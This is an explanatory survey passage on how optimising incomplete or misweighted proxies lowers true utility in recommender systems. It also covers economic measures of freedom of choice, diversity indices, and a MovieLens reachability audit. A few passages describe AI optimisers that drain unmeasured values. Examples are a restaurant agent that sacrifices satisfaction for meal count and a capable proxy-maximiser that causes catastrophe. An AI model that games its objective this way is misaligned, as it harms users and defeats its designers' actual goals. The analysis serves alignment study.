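| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the utility rise together, because some of the budget was unused and diversity and well-being were high enough that giving up a little of each was worthwhile. Utility peaks at 20, the most the budget allows, when all four features equal 5. It then falls while the proxy keeps rising, and drops below its starting value when the proxy passes about 13.4, or 94% of the proxy's maximum.

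Because the limit applies to squares, each further increase in revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. A small increase in revenue lowers diversity by an equal amount when both are at 5, but by seven times as much when revenue is at 7 and diversity is at 1. Raising the proxy from 14 to 14.1 lowers utility by 1.9, which nearly cancels what the service gained when the proxy rose from 6 to 10. Someone who looked only at the proxy would see a 1% gain.

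Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each time utility eventually fell below its starting level. Including more features helps, but may not be enough. If the proxy is a plain sum, fully optimising one feature gives a utility of 10, two features 14.1 and three 17.3. A proxy that left out only diversity would therefore still leave this service worse off than at the start.

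### How far utility can fall

Utility in this example falls by about a fifth. The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a condition under which only the floors limit how far utility can fall.

The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states that are within the cost limit and have a utility of at least *u* must be compact, setting aside the floors for now. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Moving further and further from a good state, in any direction, must therefore eventually lead to states that either exceed the cost limit or have a utility below *u*.

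Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every utility level *u*, every incomplete proxy and every feature the proxy doesn't mention, full optimisation pushes utility down to *u* or lower when that feature's floor is low enough.

Compactness leads to this result because it guarantees that one of the feasible states with a utility of at least *u* has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned feature's lower limit is low enough, the optimiser can beat that score by reducing the feature a little further and using the freed resources to raise the features the proxy measures. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with a utility of at least *u*, so its utility must be below *u*.

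Another of Neth's examples shows how much the loss of utility depends on the floor, the lowest value a feature can take. Two features satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, the true utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x*. The starting point is (3, 3), with a utility of 6. With a floor of 0 for *y*, full optimisation ends at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, so utility falls to 4.25. With a floor of −5, *x* would end at 4.32 and utility at about −0.7. Lowering the floor to −10 would raise *x* by only about 0.002 but reduce *y* by another 5, taking utility to about −5.7.

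Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender does not quite meet the conditions of the theorem, although they write that it does. The theorem requires cost to rise with every feature, but a sum of squares rises with a feature only when that feature is above zero. Cutting diversity from 0 to −1 would use up budget instead of freeing it, so even with a much lower floor, the optimiser would stop at 0 and utility would end at 14.1. In Imbue's 2021 interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, he said that either certain features end up at a minimum or utility falls without bound because nothing in the environment stops it.

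The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, lists assumptions that together are enough to make optimisation worse than doing nothing. The lowest level each feature can fall to must be low enough. The resources a feature uses and the benefit it brings must not depend on the levels of the other features, and every unit must use at least some fixed amount of resources. Each extra unit must also bring less benefit than the last, with the benefit shrinking towards zero.

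The theorem is mathematically simple, but it is useful because it shows which assumption to check in a real system, namely whether draining one feature always frees something that can raise the proxy. The NeurIPS referees disagreed about how much the theorem adds. One thought the assumption that everything rises with every feature was "doing a lot of work", and gave an almost circular paraphrase of the main theorem: utility is safe from unlimited decline only if it is possible to move without limit without causing such a decline.

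### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that compactness poorly explains why proxies fail, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The compactness condition is too weak because it ignores the starting point and the actual floors. Suppose the same recommender starts with revenue and quality at 2 and diversity and well-being at 4. The budget and the utility function have not changed, so compactness still holds. Full optimisation ends in the same state as before, but this time utility rises, from 12 to 14.1. The squares at this start add up to only 40, so more than half the budget was unused. Using it on revenue and quality gained more than the service lost by draining the other two features. Optimisation also raises utility in Neth's two-feature example, from 4 to 4.25, when the starting point is (2, 2).

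Diversity has still fallen from 4 to 0. The total rises only because the utility function weights a unit of revenue the same as a unit of diversity, and a user who came to the service for its variety might not accept that exchange. An overall gain, even in true utility, can therefore hide the complete loss of one of its components.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every goal with a limit to how bad things can get. For example, if utility can never fall below −10, every feasible state has a utility of at least −10. Ignoring the floors, the set of these states is unbounded because a feature can always be lowered further. The set is therefore not compact, and the theorem does not apply.

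But proxies can fail even when the possible harm is limited. Neth squeezes the utility in the example that starts at (3, 3) into the range from 0 to 1, using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)). This keeps every state in the same order, so the state that maximises the proxy is still worse than the start. Yet compactness holds only for the original utility.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Full optimisation drives all the unmentioned features to their floors, so it cannot end in one of these best states when Minimal Balance holds. The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance from either start because its best state has all four features at 5.

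A service can improve without reaching the best state, as it does when it starts at (2, 2, 4, 4). The Actual Balance condition therefore compares the outcome with the starting state. It holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state.

The start at (3, 3, 6, 6) satisfies Actual Balance, with diversity as the feature. Diversity begins at 6, above its floor. If it were 0, the service would do best by dividing the budget equally among the other three features. Each would then be 10 ÷ √3, or about 5.8, and utility would be about 17.3, which is less than the starting utility of 18. Fully optimising revenue and quality must bring diversity to 0, so it must lower utility, whatever the final values of the other features. The start at (2, 2, 4, 4) does not satisfy the condition, because its utility is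 only 12.

Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but a loss can happen without it. A start at (2, 2, 6, 6) has a utility of 16, too low to satisfy the condition, yet full optimisation would still reduce utility to 14.1. The condition requires the start to have higher utility than every state without diversity, including states with plenty of well-being, which optimising revenue and quality would never produce.

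Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both require less knowledge of the goal than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Actual Balance depends only on whether the starting state is better than certain other states. Squeezing the utility scale therefore changes neither condition. This matters for goals like well-being, where people may agree that one situation is better than another but be unable to say how much better.

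Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications might benefit from publishing slightly less significant papers on average, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of extra papers would make up for it. How well this argument applies to a ranking system depends on the system's history. A service that starts from a varied chronological feed has a lot to lose, whereas one that has optimised engagement for years may already be close to (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is 16 and can fall by only 1.9 more.

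### Measuring the loss

Neth also defines two measures of how much a proxy costs:

ideal proxy loss = highest feasible true utility − true utility when the proxy is at its maximum

actual proxy loss = true utility at the start − true utility when the proxy is at its maximum

The recommender's ideal loss is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 from either starting point. Its actual loss is 3.9 from (3, 3, 6, 6) and −2.1, a gain, from (2, 2, 4, 4). Minimal Balance ensures that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance does the same for the actual loss.

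The ideal loss helps a designer decide whether to seek a better measurement. Suppose that discovering and maximising the true utility, perhaps through long surveys of users, would take resources equivalent to 3 units of utility. That would be worthwhile, because the proxy loses 5.9 units. If it took 7 units, keeping the flawed proxy would be better. Unlike the balance conditions, this comparison requires a numerical scale, and the resources must be measured in the same units as the utility.

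### When the proxy includes everything

As Neth notes, a proxy could simplify a goal by giving its features the wrong weights rather than by leaving some out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every valued feature but trade them off at different rates from the true goal. Its results concern the frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. The paper proves that if the feasible states are bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind will drive utility to a given level or lower exactly when some state on the frontier has a utility that low.

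In one example, an AI agent handles a restaurant's buying and cooking, and is trained to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Buying better ingredients means serving fewer meals. Some proxies that reward both features still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

The recommender's frontier includes the state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, which has a utility of only 10. Optimising some proxy that rewards all four features therefore ends there, with a lower utility than the 14.1 that results from leaving two of them out. But Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. Modest errors in the weights can be harmless. If the proxy gave revenue and quality twice the weight of diversity and well-being, full optimisation would end with a utility of 19,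 above the starting value of 18. With ten times the weight, it would end at 15.5. Adding diversity to a company's metrics therefore gives little protection if its weight is tiny.

### Speed, uncertainty and other people

All these theorems describe where optimisation ends, but Neth points out that they don't show how quickly it gets there. In the table, utility stayed above its starting value until the proxy had nearly reached its maximum, and a real service might never optimise that far. One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is replacing the proxy regularly, before it does too much damage.

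The optimiser could also take a far worse route than the one in the table, because the basic model allows it to be wasteful. From (3, 3, 6, 6), it could raise revenue and quality to 3.1 and cut diversity and well-being straight to 0. The proxy would rise from 6 to 6.2, while utility would fall from 18 to 6.2. Further optimisation would then raise utility to 14.1. So even the pattern of utility rising and then falling depends on assumptions about the route.

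The model also treats the effects of every change as certain. Neth suggests reading each feature as an expected value. This extends the theorems to uncertain outcomes but ignores any concern about how the features vary together. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead model both the designer's goal and the environment as uncertain, with a proxy that contains only limited information about the goal. They prove that under some conditions a highly capable AI system that maximises the proxy produces catastrophic results, while random behaviour is safe because serious harm takes skill. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The danger of optimising too hard therefore does not depend on effects being certain or on dividing value into a list of features.

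Only the optimiser changes anything in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. On a real video site, creators change what they make when the ranking changes, and users may leave for a competitor. Neth observes that such outside influences might stop an optimiser from draining every unmentioned feature, but that relying on this would be unwise. Outside influences also make the problem harder to detect. If a community's well-being declines, the ranking may be the cause, or it may be helping while something else causes the decline.

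### Does diversity compete with engagement?

The proof that features the proxy omits fall to their minimum assumes that cutting diversity always frees something the system can use to raise the proxy score. There is some support for this in ranking systems, where an unfamiliar item takes a place that a safer choice could have filled. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a user study of a recommender with an optional mode for more diverse results. The click rate was 65.4% for standard recommendations and 3.3 percentage points lower for the diverse ranking. This suggests a mild trade-off, although users could turn the diverse mode on and off themselves, which may have affected the comparison.

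Other work suggests that the relationship varies between people. *PCap* (2026) reports tests of caps designed to make results more varied on Facebook Marketplace, a site for buying and selling goods. Uniform caps increased the variety of what people saw, but not the number of clicks or sessions. Caps adjusted to the individual worked best for users with unusually narrow or broad interests. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) describes diversity as key to keeping customers, but notes that tolerance for it may differ between users. The claim about keeping customers comes from the paper's review of earlier research, not from a new experiment.

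The conflict between engagement and the user's interests may also depend on the method of recommendation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a system that repeatedly suggests items to a user. In this model, the policy that maximises engagement differs from the one that maximises the user's utility, but a third policy comes close to the maximum of both. The third policy works because a system that shows several items at once can use some of the places to explore the user's tastes, with little loss of engagement.

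If people get bored with repetitive recommendations, the shared limit changes. Suppose that, in the four-feature recommender, engagement is easiest to produce when diversity is at 2, and moving away from 2 in either direction uses up budget. In the limit, (diversity − 2)² then replaces diversity². Fully optimising revenue and quality would now leave diversity at 2 instead of 0, with utility at 16.1, but the best state under the new limit has diversity at 7. A proxy based on engagement preserves only as much diversity as is required for engagement, which may be much less than people want.

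Diversity in these studies means the variety of items the system shows. A user's reachable set also includes items the system would recommend if the user behaved differently. These additional items take up no screen space, so a limit on space does not in itself push an optimiser to shrink the set, but the set could still shrink as a side effect of how the system scores items. Researchers need to measure the reachable set directly to find out whether this happens.

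## How to measure the options a person has

If a film service removes three thrillers from the films a subscriber can reach and adds a documentary, she has fewer films but may have a better selection. Deciding whether her options have grown or shrunk requires a rule for comparing sets of options. Economists call this the problem of ranking opportunity sets. An opportunity set is a collection of options from which a person will pick one.

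Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, explains why the options a person doesn't pick might matter. Foster's example is Jill, a new graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. In one case this is the only career open to her, and in the other she picks it from a wide range of attractive careers. Economists usually evaluate only the outcome, which is the same in both cases. Foster, who builds on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, argues that Jill has more freedom in the second case.

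### Why three axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms:

- Any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

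Together, the axioms allow only one ranking, by the number of options, though each axiom looks harmless by itself. A thriller alone and a comedy alone offer equal freedom. By the third axiom, adding a drama to each keeps them equal, so a thriller and a drama offer as much freedom as a comedy and a drama. A drama alone also offers as much freedom as a documentary alone, so adding a comedy to each makes a comedy and a drama equal in freedom to a comedy and a documentary. The thriller and drama therefore offer as much freedom as the comedy and documentary, although the two pairs share no film. Swapping one item at a time in this way shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

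Larger sets must also rank above smaller ones. A thriller and a drama rank above a thriller alone, by the second axiom. Adding a comedy to both sets gives a set of three that ranks above a set of two. Since all sets of two rank equally, any set of three ranks above any set of two, and the same reasoning applies to larger sets.

Pattanaik and Xu call this a "naive principle" and do not recommend it. In a passage quoted in *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993), they blame the third axiom because it ignores how similar the options are. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives an example. Someone who can travel only in a blue car may have the same freedom as someone who can travel only by train. If both can now also use a red car, they still have equal freedom under the third axiom, even though the first person can choose only the colour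 of the car while the second can choose between a car and a train.

Foster blames the first axiom instead. He weakens the second so that an extra option may add no freedom, and finds that this allows only one other ranking, in which all sets offer equal freedom. He also weakens the third, so that it applies when options are added but not when they are removed. This allows rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. As long as the first axiom stands, rankings cannot depend on the quality of the options.

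Both diagnoses are right, but they concern different omissions. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that without the first axiom, each option can have its own weight, and a set's freedom can be the sum of its options' weights. A life with enough food and basic liberties then counts for more than one of starvation and repression. But a sum of weights still satisfies the third axiom, so a red car adds the same amount whether the alternative is a blue car or a train. Similarity can affect the ranking only if the third axiom changes too.

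Foster takes the theorem to describe what is possible when nothing distinguishes one option from another. A ranking system's situation is different because it has a relevance score for every item it considers.

### The best option and the value of flexibility

The usual alternative in economics is the indirect-utility ranking, which values a set of options by its best member. If Jill knows what she wants and can choose freely, she will take the best option, so the others make no difference to what she gets. This ranking improves on counting because adding a bad film to a list of good ones doesn't raise the list's value, but Jill's two situations are still ranked as equal.

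Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) studies people who first choose a set of options and later choose one option from it. In his model, a set is always at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and two sets combined can be strictly better than either alone. The indirect-utility ranking, which ranks each set by its best option, never places the combined set strictly above both, because its best option is already in one of them.

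The combination can be better if people don't yet know what they will want. Someone packing for a trip might take a thriller and a history book and read only one. The other book was still worth taking, because she couldn't tell when she packed which one she would want to read.

The economist Kenneth Arrow turned this idea into a number, which Foster describes as follows. List the preferences a person might turn out to have, give each a probability, find the best option in the set under each one, and average:

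value of set *S* = *p*₁ × (best of *S* under preference 1) + *p*₂ × (best of *S* under preference 2) + …

This measure is the expected best choice. Nehring (1999) later derived it from axioms about choice under uncertainty. Its drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities and value every option on a common scale.

Foster proposed effective freedom as a way to compare sets of options in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (1993). One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference the person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. It offers more if its best option is also better under at least one of those preferences.

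Foster illustrates this with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on others the reverse. Four films range from mostly dancing to mostly fighting, so she ranks them in opposite orders depending on her mood. In either mood, though, she would rather choose between the two extreme films than between the two in the middle, because the extreme pair always includes her favourite.

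Effective freedom leaves many sets unranked. For example, it doesn't determine whether Kamala is better off with only the dance film or only the fight film. Foster ranks every pair of sets by counting how many items in the whole catalogue each set can replace. A set can replace an item if it contains something at least as good under every preference that might arise. If only one preference is possible, this count ranks sets by their best option. If every logically possible preference might arise, it becomes Pattanaik and Xu's count of the number of options in the set. The two approaches are therefore extremes of a single method, and they differ in how much anyone knows about what the person will want.

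### Two lists of five

Suppose a service can show a user one of two lists. List A holds five thrillers, worth 9, 9, 8, 8 and 8 to her today. List B holds a thriller worth 9, a comedy worth 8, a documentary worth 7, a drama worth 6 and a concert worth 5. There is a 30% chance that her mood will change tomorrow, so that documentaries are worth 9 to her, thrillers are worth 2 and everything else keeps its value.

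The expected value of the best choice is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 for List A and 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 = 9 for List B.

| Measure | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 5 | 5 |
| Best item today | 9 | 9 |
| Mean relevance today | 8.4 | 7 |
| Expected best choice tomorrow | 6.9 | 9 |

The lists tie on the number of items and on their best item, but List A has the higher mean relevance. The mean would be the right measure if the service played one item at random, because it is the relevance the user would get on average. It is a poor measure when she chooses for herself, because she can ignore the concert.

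List B also offers more effective freedom, however likely her mood is to change. Its best item is as good as List A's today and better if her mood changes. If the catalogue contained only the ten items in the two lists, List A could replace only the six thrillers, while List B could replace all ten items.

List B scores higher partly because it gives up nothing today. If its thriller were worth only 8, its expected best choice would be 8.3, still well above List A's 6.9. But List A would then be better if the chance of a change in mood were below one in eight. Variety protects against such a change, but the protection can be worth less than what the person gives up to get it.

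Giving some credit to every item in a list does not solve the problem either. Foster describes a ranking by Sen that compares the best item in one set with the best in the other, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. List A equals List B in first place and beats it in the other four, so List A ranks as offering more freedom. The extra thrillers raise its rank because they are good, although they all suit the same mood.

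A relevance score has the same limitation. The documentary in List B scores 7 whether it is the only item that would suit her if her mood changed or one of fifty documentaries on the page. Adding up or averaging such scores rewards items for resembling what she would choose today and gives unchosen options no value of their own.

### Ranking sets by how different the options are

A person's possible future moods are hard to list, so some economists instead measure how much the options differ from one another. A set of very different options is more likely to include something suitable, whatever the person comes to want.

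The simplest method sorts options into groups of similar things and counts the groups. Bervoets and Gravel attribute it to a later paper by the two economists who derived the simple count. Sorted by genre, List A has one group and List B has five. The method treats any two options as either similar or not, so it can't reflect that a drama is more like a thriller than a concert is.

Bervoets and Gravel use more detailed information, a ranking of all pairs of options from most to least dissimilar. They prove that three axioms lead to a rule that compares sets only by their most dissimilar pair. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel between two cities. By this rule, a person who can only walk or take the train has as much diversity as someone who can also cycle or drive. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge that this is counterintuitive and suggest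 using the next most dissimilar pairs to break ties.

Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space whose dimensions are measurable characteristics. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the existing ones, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Suppose films differ only in how violent they are, and a list has films rated 2 and 8 out of 10. Adding a film rated 9 would increase freedom because it extends the range, but adding one rated 5 would not.

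One of her reasons is that people who choose repeatedly can mix the options. This reasoning works well for food or spending, where a person can take some of each, but it is less convincing for films, because watching a gentle film on Monday and a violent one on Tuesday does not replace a moderately violent film. Her ranking also stays the same if every option shifts by the same amount in the same direction, so if one of the dimensions were quality, five terrible films could count as offering as much freedom as five excellent ones.

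In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu instead count only essential options, those whose removal would reduce the freedom that a set offers. To compare two sets, they combine them, find the essential options in the combined set and count how many come from each set. If every option is always essential, this method gives the same ranking as the simple count. If exactly one option is essential in each set, it gives the indirect-utility ranking.

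The rule can produce circular rankings. For example, the options might be one superb thriller, three lesser thrillers that nobody would want if the superb one were available, and two documentaries that some people would always want. The three lesser thrillers beat the two documentaries by three to two, and the documentaries beat the superb thriller by two to one. But the superb thriller beats the three lesser ones, because none of them is essential when it is available. Puppe and Xu prove that the rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive conditions, and conclude that a good ranking needs more information than which options are essential.

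### Indices that engineers use

Engineers rarely compute any of these rankings. They use indices of range that are easier to calculate from a list of recommendations.

Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user during some period. It describes the service as a whole and can mislead about what individual users are offered. If a service with 10,000 films shows 250 subscribers 40 films each, with no overlap, its coverage is 100%, but each subscriber is shown only 0.4% of the catalogue. Each subscriber's 40 films might also all belong to one genre, such as westerns or thrillers.

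Shannon entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over categories. It is the sum of −*s* × log₂(*s*) over the categories, where *s* is each category's share of the list. List A has one genre and an entropy of 0. List B has five equal shares and an entropy of 2.32, the highest possible with five genres. Bervoets and Gravel object that entropy ignores how different the categories are. By this measure, a world divided equally between two species of fly is as diverse as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses.

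Within-list dissimilarity, also called intra-list distance, does take these differences into account. It is the average distance between all pairs of items in a list of *n*:

dissimilarity = 2 ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)) × (sum of the distances between all pairs)

If items of the same genre are at distance 0 and items of different genres are at distance 1, List A scores 0 and List B scores 1. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, notes that the formula works for any kind of item because it leaves open what makes two items different. The designer has to decide that, as well as how much dissimilarity is enough. The formula covers only the current list, not what the user has seen before or what else was available.

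Entropy and within-list dissimilarity can both fall when a user gains options. Combining the two lists gives ten items, six of them thrillers. Entropy falls from List B's 2.32 to 1.77, and average dissimilarity falls from 1 to 0.67, although everything in List B is still there. These drops make sense for a page with limited space, where more thrillers mean less of something else, but they make both indices unsuitable as measures of everything a person could choose.

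The two indices also don't measure whether anyone would want the items. A page of five unrelated things that the user dislikes would score as high as List B, so an engineer who used either index as a target could raise it by filling the page with unwanted items.

Diversity-aware relevance measures try to avoid this by combining relevance and variety. The best known is alpha-nDCG, a version of NDCG that reduces an item's credit if earlier items in the list have already covered the same need. If each item belongs to one genre and the user might want any of them, the item in position *i* earns:

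credit = (1 − α)^(number of earlier items in the same genre) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1)

As with NDCG, the total is then scaled so that the best ordering of the available items scores 1. With α at 0, repetition doesn't lower the score, and both lists score 1. With α at 0.5, each further thriller gets half the credit of the previous one, before the reduction for position. List B still scores 1, while List A falls to about 0.52.

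In this simple form, alpha-nDCG treats every genre as equally wanted. More detailed versions can weight genres differently, but someone still has to decide which needs a user might have, just as Foster's method requires a list of possible preferences.

Accuracy scores do not show how varied a service's recommendations are. Vrijenhoek trained several standard recommenders on a public Microsoft news dataset. One favoured sport, while another almost always put articles about food and recipes among its top three. At the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, other researchers found that models with similar performance recommended very different kinds of content. A company could switch between such models and change what its readers see without noticeably affecting its accuracy scores.

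### When more options do not help

Many additional options are worthless to the person who gets them. Foster adapts an example from Sen in which everyone agrees that three options are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" and that three others are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Adding a dismal option to a set that contains a great one does not increase effective freedom, since nobody would ever pick it. Simple counting would treat the addition as a gain, but measures based on possible preferences would not. In the example with two moods, the user would only ever pick the thriller or the documentary from List B, so the expected value of the best choice would be the same with those two items alone as with all five.

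But the result depends on which preferences the system treats as possible. If it rules out any interest in documentaries, List B has no advantage over List A. A recommender that infers taste from past behaviour may have little evidence about preferences that a user has never had a chance to show. Variety indices are cruder, but they don't require a forecast of preferences. Without the documentary, List B would still have a comedy worth 8, and the expected value of its best choice would be 8.7.

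More options can also be a burden. Foster's claim that a larger set offers more opportunity holds only if the extra effort of deciding does not outweigh the benefit. That condition often fails for news. The BBC publishes about 200 items a day, and Vrijenhoek calculates that reading them at one minute each would take more than three hours. In a 2024 survey, almost 40% of people said they avoided at least some news, and people report feeling overwhelmed by the amount.

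Suppose that looking at each item reduces the value the user gets by 0.2 units, and that she looks at the whole list before choosing. List B is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 to her, and the two lists combined are worth 9 − 2 = 7, so the larger set is worse, contrary to the usual assumption that extra options do no harm. But List A takes as long to look through as List B, so it also loses 1 unit and is worth only 5.9. The burden comes from the number of items on the page, so it is a reason for short lists rather than uniform ones. A service can also keep options within reach without showing them all on the screen.

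Extra options help only if the user makes the choice. Foster points out that if chance picks the item, adding a worse-than-average one lowers the set's expected value. If a mortal enemy picks, a larger set can make things worse but never better. A video site that automatically plays the next item falls somewhere between these cases and a free choice, depending on how well its aims match the user's and how easily she can pick something else.

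People sometimes have good reasons to want fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model so that a person may prefer commitment in some circumstances. Someone who wants to sleep might prefer a phone without short videos because she expects that she would watch them. For her, a smaller set is better even if looking through the options takes no effort.

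This is an argument for letting people limit their own options, for example by blocking short videos after midnight. It does not justify a system that removes the videos because it predicts that the user won't click. The remaining options could be identical in both cases, so a measure also has to record who removed the videos and whether the user can bring them back.

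## What users can reach in a recommender system

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) introduces a method that uses the recommendation model itself to calculate which items a user could reach. A log of past behaviour does not show this. The method identifies what is possible rather than predicting what users will do. For example, it can identify videos that someone may never see, even after drastically changing their viewing habits.

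### Reachability, recourse and availability

An item is reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would cause the system to recommend it. Dean and colleagues consider two kinds of change. In a history edit, the user revises her existing ratings. In a reaction, she keeps those ratings and rates a batch of new items.

A user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items that she can reach. The difficulty of recourse is how much her ratings would have to change, on average, for her to reach one of those items. The change is measured from the ratings she gave or, for new items, from the ratings the system predicts she will give.

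Item availability is the percentage of items that at least one user could reach. Catalogue coverage can be low simply because users have similar tastes, but an unavailable item cannot be recommended to anyone, whatever users do. High availability does not guarantee much recourse, because every item might be reachable by someone while each user can reach only a few.

### Users and films as lists of numbers

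Dean and colleagues focus on matrix factorisation, a standard method for predicting ratings. The known ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most of the cells are empty. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each number in the user's vector by the matching number in the film's vector and adds up the results. During training, it adjusts all the vectors until these sums are close to the known ratings, and it can then use the vectors to fill in the empty cells.

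The length of the vectors is called the dimension of the model. With two dimensions, the first number might reflect suspense and the second humour, although the numbers that a real system learns rarely have such neat meanings. Consider four films:

- a thriller at (1, 0)
- a comedy at (0, 1)
- a documentary at (−1, −1)
- a crime comedy at (0.4, 0.4)

A user at (1, 1) likes both suspense and humour. Her predicted score for the crime comedy is 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. The table shows the scores for her and three other users.

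| User vector | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary | Crime comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |

The crime comedy never comes first, even for the user who seems to be its natural audience. Trying more users would not help. For a user at (*x*, *y*), the thriller scores *x*, the comedy *y*, the documentary −*x* − *y* and the crime comedy 0.4*x* + 0.4*y*. The last of these is always a weighted average of the other three:

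0.4*x* + 0.4*y* = (7/15) × *x* + (7/15) × *y* + (1/15) × (−*x* − *y*)

Because the weights add up to 1, the crime comedy's score is a weighted average of the other films' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. At best, the crime comedy is in a four-way tie for first place, when the user is at exactly (0, 0).

On a graph, the thriller, the comedy and the documentary are the corners of a triangle with the crime comedy inside. Dean and colleagues prove that when a system shows only its top-scoring item, the available items are exactly the corners of the convex hull of all the item vectors, which in this example is the triangle. Any item that is not a corner is a weighted average of other items, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. Each corner lies further out than all the other items in some direction, and a user whose vector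 points that way gets it first.

Two features of real systems relax this rule. First, they usually show several items and skip those the user has already seen. The user at (1, 0) would get the crime comedy on a page that shows two films, or in first place once she had seen the thriller. Second, most models add a fixed bonus to each film's score based on how well liked it is overall. With a bonus 0.3 higher than the others', the crime comedy would score 1.1 for the user at (1, 1) and rank first. An item inside the hull remains unavailable only if its bonus is no higher than the weighted average of the others' bonuses, so films with low average ratings are at a disadvantage.

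### The MovieLens audit

Dean and colleagues tested the idea on MovieLens 10M, a public dataset with about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 users. They trained models with dimensions from 16 to 512, using a method that other researchers had recently shown to be among the most accurate on this data.

Checking every possible user vector takes too long when the page holds several films, so the researchers used a shortcut. For each film, they imagined a user whose vector equals the film's own and checked whether the film made that user's list. If it did, the film is certainly available. If it did not, some other user might still get it, so the results are lower bounds on availability. In the four-film example, the shortcut misses the crime comedy, which is available on a page with two places. For a user at the film's own vector, (0.4, 0.4), it scores 0.32, behind the thriller and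 the comedy at 0.4 each, but it comes second for the user at (1, 0).

Dean and colleagues lengthened the list to allow for films that users have already seen. For example, if a service shows five films and its users have seen up to 95, the researchers would check whether each film could make the top 100.

In the smallest model, only about 60% of the films passed this test for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. The other 4,000 or so may have been out of reach for all of these users, though the shortcut probably missed some films that were available. In the models with 256 and 512 dimensions, about 99% passed, even with the shortest lists.

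At every model size Dean and colleagues examined, the films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than those that passed. Popularity did not fully determine the result, because some films passed while others equally popular failed. The pattern was similar but less consistent in data on 23,835 artists from the music service LastFM, where small models left an even larger share of the catalogue in doubt.

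### Why larger models can give less recourse

With larger models, more films could be recommended to at least one user, but an individual user did not always gain more ability to change her own recommendations. She can change the vector that represents her in the model only by changing ratings.

Dean and colleagues assume that the film vectors stay fixed and that the system recalculates a user's vector to fit her new ratings. Each rating she can adjust moves her vector along one line. Suppose she has not seen any of the four films, her fixed ratings hold her second number at −2, and the only rating she can adjust changes her first number. The comedy scores −2 for her whatever she does. The thriller scores *x* and the documentary 2 − *x*, so one of them always scores at least 1 and outscores the comedy. She can reach the thriller and the documentary but not the comedy, which other users can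 easily reach. If she could also adjust her rating of a sufficiently different film, she could move anywhere on the graph.

A user needs more adjustable ratings to move freely in a model with more dimensions. Five ratings can cover nearly a third of the directions in a 16-dimensional model but only about 1% of those in a 512-dimensional one. She is guaranteed full recourse if every item is available, she can adjust at least as many ratings as the model has dimensions, and the rated items' vectors point in independent directions.

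Experiments with 100 randomly chosen MovieLens users fit this account. When users could edit their whole history, recourse rose with the number of films they had rated and then levelled off. It levelled off sooner in small models, while large models gave more recourse to users with long histories. When users could only react to five new films, small models gave more recourse than large ones. The calculation included only the 1,000 most-rated films and let users give any rating between 0 and 5, such as 3.37, so it overstates users' recourse.

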